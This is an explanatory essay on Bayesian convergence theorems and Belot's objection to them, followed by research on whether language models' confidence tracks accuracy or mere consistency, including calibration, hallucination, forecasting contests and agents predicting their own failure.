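Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds that it favours heads, and each tail halves them. If it does favour heads, 30 tosses will typically produce about 20 heads and 10 tails, which multiplies the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Someone who started out 50 percent sure would then be 99.9 percent sure.

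People who start with very different beliefs would also come to agree. After those 30 tosses, someone who was initially 90 percent sure that the coin favours heads would be 99.99 percent sure, and someone who was only 10 percent sure would be 99.1 percent sure. But a person who gave the true hypothesis no chance would never change their mind. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind for forecasters who agree about which events have zero probability.

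The general theorem about truth goes back to Paul Lévy and Joseph Doob. Let $H$ be any hypothesis about an endless stream of data, such as "the frequency of rain will stay above a half from some day on". Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, state the result as

$$P\Big(\lim_{n\to\infty}P(H\mid\text{first }n\text{ observations})=1\text{ if }H\text{ is true, and }0\text{ if it is false}\Big)=1 .$$

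Again, the outer probability is the forecaster's own. The theorem also requires the endless stream to settle whether $H$ is true. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) describes someone who hears the results of coin tosses and has to work out both the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but never the denomination.

In the coin case, the forecaster's confidence is well founded, because any initial probabilities that don't rule out any possible bias will lead to the truth in practice. This can fail when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes. Belot cites a 1963 result by David Freedman in which a forecaster doesn't rule out the true hypothesis but becomes steadily more confident of a false one.

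### Belot's objection

Belot argues that these theorems count against the Bayesian account of rationality because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory. He calls it "orgulity," an old word for pride.

Belot's examples are questions that no finite amount of data can settle. Suppose a machine prints a 0 or a 1 every day, and we ask whether it will eventually print only 0s. After any number of days, both answers are still possible. He calls a forecaster open-minded about such a question if, whatever has happened so far, some further data would raise their probability for "yes" to at least 50 percent and other data would lower it below 50 percent.

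Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the machine can't break and will print the result of a fair coin toss every day forever. Otherwise, it has a 10 percent chance of breaking each day, and prints only 0s once it has broken. If it prints a 1 on day 20, it hasn't broken yet, and the forecaster's probability that it will eventually print only 0s is 11 percent. Ten 0s in a row raise this to 96 percent. A 1 on day 31 lowers it to 4 percent, and ten more 0s raise it to 88 percent.

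Somebody who wanted to fool this forecaster could keep printing runs of 0s, each long enough to make "yes" look likely, and end each run with a 1. The right answer would be "no", because the 1s never stop, but the forecaster would keep changing their mind forever. Belot proves that every open-minded forecaster can be fooled by sequences like this.

Belot also proves that the sequences on which the forecaster fails are, in one sense, typical. Suppose two players take turns extending a sequence, each adding as many digits as they like, and one wants the forecaster to reach the truth while the other wants to prevent it. The player who wants to prevent it can always win. In topological terms, the sequences on which the forecaster succeeds form a "meagre", or negligibly small, set. Yet the forecaster gives that set a probability of one. Belot complains that coherence doesn't let forecasters give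 their own failure any probability above zero.

In 2016, Adam Elga replied that the theorem relies on countable additivity. Under this rule, if the possibilities on an infinite list are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians, including Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finite lists. Elga described a forecaster who follows the weaker rule and gives a positive probability to failing to reach the truth. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart later showed that such forecasters can give positive probability to every failure that is typical in Belot's sense.

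Gong and colleagues doubt that this deserves to be called modesty. They show that forecasters of this kind can have "deceptive" credences, meaning that they become certain of a falsehood whenever they don't become certain of the truth. A forecaster can't tell the two kinds of certainty apart, so even one who admits a chance of deception won't notice when it happens and will act exactly as if they had found the truth.

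Jessi Cisewski, Kadane and other colleagues objected in 2018 to Belot's sense of "typical". In almost any long series of tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of heads settles near 50 percent. But the sequences that do this form a topologically negligible set. In a topologically typical sequence, the frequency keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 100 percent forever. Someone who based their beliefs on topology would have to take that possibility seriously for every coin and every rainfall record. The group argued that Belot's standard is therefore self-defeating, because following it also requires extreme opinions.

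This seems a good reason not to read "typical" as "likely". It doesn't fully answer Belot, who can say that the forecaster's certainty of success is unjustified even if failure isn't likely.

In *Pride and Probability* (2024), Zaffora Blando examines how widely the objection applies, without taking a side on whether it succeeds. She classifies questions by their complexity and finds that success is typical in both senses for several classes, roughly those whose questions are close to being settled by finite data. "Will the machine ever print a 1?" is a simple case. A single 1 settles it, so an otherwise open-minded forecaster could fail only on the sequence with no 1s. But every sufficiently complex class also contains questions on which failure is typical. "Will it eventually print only 0s?" is a hard case because no finite amount of data can settle it.

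Most questions people ask a weather model are far simpler than that. We will know by tomorrow night whether it rains in Atlanta tomorrow, and anyone who keeps a record of such forecasts will soon see the forecaster's errors. Even for these questions, as Zaffora Blando says, the theorem offers no guarantee from outside the forecaster's own point of view. It also gives no time by which the forecaster's beliefs must get close to the truth, so a forecaster who has become 99 percent sure of something can't use the theorem to tell whether they are finally approaching the truth or seeing another long run of 0s.

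## What a language model's confidence tracks

A language model can give a probability that its own answer is right. That probability might track whether the answer is right, or only how consistently the model gives it. A competent model is usually right when it gives the same answer every time, so these two possibilities are hard to tell apart except on questions where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

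### Predicting one's own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a question listed its options as (A), (B) and (C), the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated across many subjects. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

The researchers used two methods for open questions. In the first, the model wrote an answer, and then they asked it for the probability that the answer was true. In the second, they trained an extra output to predict, before the model answered, whether it would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two-thirds.

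P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. It was 18 percent for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78 percent, although they had never trained it on questions with articles attached.

It transferred less well to new kinds of task. The table gives the largest model's AUROC and Brier score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen one it can't, so guessing would score 0.5. A lower Brier score is better, and a P(IK) of 50 percent for every question would score 0.25.

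| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on first four tasks | Brier, trained on first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

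P(IK) is the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well by whether the model could answer them, but the probabilities themselves were poorly calibrated. On the story passages, P(IK) was low for almost everything, and its Brier score was worse than it would have been with a prediction of 50 percent every time.

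Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for anyone. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 0.41 on those that only B answered correctly. B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. Each model's P(IK) therefore partly reflected what that model knew, but the difference averaged only about six percentage points.

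### Accuracy nearby, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn from this kind of training. They used ten small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning, so the researchers could calculate two quantities exactly from the probabilities on the $M$ options:

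$$\text{accuracy}=p(\text{right option}),\qquad \text{consistency}=1+\frac{1}{\ln M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\ln p_j .$$

Consistency is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if the model spreads it evenly. It measures how often the model would repeat an answer, and it doesn't depend on which option is right. With four options, for example:

| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
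|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

Yax and colleagues trained a copy of each model to predict the original model's accuracy on each question. They tested the copies on topics left out of training, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology might be tested on ophthalmology. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of the gain may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence, because the untrained models stated a percentage in words, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from the network's internal activity.

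On the medical test questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on questions the model consistently answered correctly, but also on many it consistently got wrong. It never fell below 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, even on questions where the model almost always chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

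The other models mostly followed the same pattern. Averaged over all ten, the correlation of confidence with accuracy was 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency on science and medicine, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

Yax and colleagues suspected that the arithmetic test was too similar to its training set. The test contained multiplications by a single digit, and the models had already trained on harder multiplications and on additions of a single digit. So the researchers tested every trained model on every subject. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence still tracked accuracy on arithmetic, but it tracked consistency on science and medicine. For models trained on science or medicine, confidence tracked consistency on every subject.

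The pattern also held for individual questions. The researchers measured the average distance in meaning between each of 38,581 test questions and its 100 closest training questions. The further a question was from the training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

On science and medicine, confidence began to follow consistency early in training. With more training, confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but it still followed consistency on the held-out topics.

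One possible explanation was that the training had simply copied the spread of the network's answer probabilities, since the researchers had read confidence from the last layer, which the network also uses to calculate those probabilities. They repeated the experiment with confidence read from the middle of the network. Contrary to what copying would predict, confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, while its tendency to follow accuracy instead on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

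Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because it is available for any question. They compare accuracy to third-person knowledge, because the model learns it from a record of its performance, as an outside observer could. They suggest that a model may be unable to detect its firmly held false beliefs from the inside, since these can produce the same internal signal as true ones.

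The experiment is strong evidence for this in one respect, because the models had an answer key for up to 100,000 questions and an explicit incentive to predict their own accuracy. Their failure on new topics therefore did not come from a lack of outcomes to learn from. But the experiment covers only small models that answer without reasoning. And a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar medical topics is useful, even if it comes mostly through consistency.

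### Stated confidence in other models

Other tests of stated confidence have had mixed results. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) let models commit to an answer or opt out. The models' stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same 100 trivia questions and found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than self-agreement did. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other. Self-agreement, measured by comparing each answer with three more from the same model, had an AUROC of 0.77 and 0.79.

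This doesn't refute Yax and colleagues, because three extra answers give a crude measure of consistency, with only four possible values, and the two models made just 17 mistakes between them. In six of those, all three extra answers supported the mistake. Stated confidence also depended on wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in different but equivalent words, the scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

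On an unfamiliar task, a language model can be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing authors' ages from their writing. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right, with a correlation of 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 reported about 88 percent confidence almost every time. Across the six, a confidence score was better at predicting which model had produced it than whether the answer was correct.

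### When agreement can stand in for accuracy

Under one condition, agreement shows exactly how often a system is wrong, without an answer key. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found this with image-recognition networks in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*. They trained pairs of networks on the same pictures, changing only the random starting parameters or the order of the pictures, and counted how often the two gave different labels to new pictures. That rate was close to each network's error rate. In one set of networks with different starting parameters, pairs disagreed on 30.7 percent of the new pictures, and the networks' error rate was 33.7 percent.

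Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates must be equal, on average, if the networks are calibrated as a group. Take all the yes-or-no questions to which 80 percent of independently trained networks say yes. If we pick two networks at random, they disagree when one says yes and the other says no, which has a probability of

$$0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32 .$$

Calibration means that yes is the right answer to 80 percent of these questions. On those, a random network is wrong 20 percent of the time, and on the others it is wrong 80 percent of the time. The overall error is therefore also

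$$0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32 .$$

The same reasoning applies to every other level of agreement, so it applies to all the questions together. But the disagreement depends only on the networks, while the error also depends on the world:

| How often yes is right when 80% of networks say yes | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
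| 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Someone who saw only the networks' answers couldn't tell which row applied. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. They had no theory of when networks would be calibrated as a group, and checking whether they are requires the labels their method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular. They point out that the disagreement rate is the error that the group of networks predicts for itself, so guaranteeing that this prediction is correct means assuming calibration. They also tested the assumption on 25 networks trained on a standard set of small photographs. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on new photographs from the same set, and it was worse overall on a set that included pictures from another source. Calibration therefore tends to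 fail on unfamiliar data, where people most want an estimate of the error.

The equality sometimes held even on unfamiliar data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on others, such as paintings, cartoons and sketches. For networks first trained on a large general collection, the equality held approximately for all but three combinations of styles, one of which was training on photographs and testing on sketches. Kirsch and Gal also found a nearly straight-line relationship between disagreement and error, which the calibration theory doesn't explain.

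The result also applies to repeated answers from one model, if its probabilities are calibrated. This helps explain why consistency was such a good substitute for accuracy in Yax and colleagues' models, and why it failed when a model was confidently wrong. If a model puts 97 percent on one wrong option out of four and splits the rest evenly, two of its answers will differ only about 6 percent of the time, but each will be wrong 99 percent of the time.

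### Calibrated to text, calibrated to facts

A language model can be well calibrated and still produce many falsehoods, because the outcomes in pre-training are pieces of text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions it has to. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible falsehood from a model.)

Suppose the text consists of true sentences about people's birthdays, and 20 percent of the sentences in any new sample concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. To match the text, a model must produce sentences about such people 20 percent of the time. It can't know their birthdays, so the best it can do is spread its probability over 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong. About 19.9 percent of its sentences will therefore be false, even though every sentence it trained on was true.

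*Innovation* (2026) restates the general result that the share of false statements must roughly equal the "missing mass", the probability that a new statement from the source of the training data is a fact the data did not contain. The argument assumes that true statements are rare among the possible statements missing from the data, and that there is no way to tell which of these are more likely to be true. These assumptions fit birthdays but are less plausible for facts that follow a pattern, such as sums.

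The same model could be perfectly calibrated about the facts. If asked for the probability that a stranger's birthday is 3 March, it could correctly give 1 in 365. The falsehoods appear when it outputs a single date as a plain statement. A model could avoid them by writing "I don't know", but its output would then no longer match the text it learned from.

Calibration to text can also make a model's confidence about facts wrong, because the model must assign a high probability to any mistake that is common in writing.

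In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to models that answer questions, search for documents or reason. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. They also blame tests that reward a model for always answering for hallucinations. If a right answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the model's expected score.

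When Kadavath and colleagues had a model check its answers and kept only those that it rated more than 50 percent likely to be true, the remaining answers were substantially more accurate. This filter removes guesses that the model considers doubtful, but it would not remove a mistake that the model is confident about.

### Questions nobody can have answered yet

Forecasting contests avoid one problem with answer keys, because the outcomes don't exist when the models are trained. A model can't have memorised the answer, and repeating what most people wrote will lower its score if most people turn out to be wrong.

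The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between AI systems and people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, well within what chance would produce ($p=0.935$). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four professionals still ranked above every bot individually. Agreement among more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

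This is better evidence of a link to the world than calibration on old trivia. Bots can match skilled people on such questions only if the bots' probabilities contain a good deal of information about what is going to happen. But a bot may get that information through other people, from news reports or other forecasters.

A second contest, ForecastBench, illustrates the problem. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably level with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. ForecastBench gives entrants the current betting-market price for some questions. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that no entrant had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number tested (527). An entrant that copied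 the price would have done better than most. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't clearly beat the price either, so these results cast doubt on what those questions measure but give no reason to rank people above machines.

### Agents that predict their own failure

Many language models now work as agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. An agent that could predict its own failure early could stop or ask for help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained one to make this prediction. At every step of a simulated household task, a small model stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, the model received a reward for each step, which was larger when that step's Brier score was lower.

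Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the agent learning how often it fails. Only 5.7 percent of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always reported 5.7 percent confidence would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054.

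Training also made the agent's high confidence a better sign of success. Among the 10 percent of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent, compared with 20 percent for early steps in general. To find the source of this gain, Hathidara separated comparisons between tasks from comparisons between attempts at the same task. After training, the agent was better at recognising from its first step which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

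This resembles the third-person knowledge that Yax and colleagues describe, because the agent had learned its record on different kinds of task. In a second environment, a set of text adventure games, it also improved at distinguishing attempts at the same task, but only in the first few steps.

The number of steps an agent has taken can predict success about as well as its confidence can, because long attempts usually fail. In recordings from three environments, Hathidara could predict success from the step number and output length alone, with AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. The trained agents' confidence scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and likewise found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat the step number.

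Lin and colleagues also show that calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration about the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, and reports 90 percent confidence each time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten steps right in 35 percent of attempts. If all its mistakes fall in the same tenth of attempts, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and if every attempt contains exactly one mistake, it never succeeds. Its confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. In the real tasks, mistakes at different steps were linked, and some of the overconfidence appeared only late in an attempt, so averaging over all the steps hid it.
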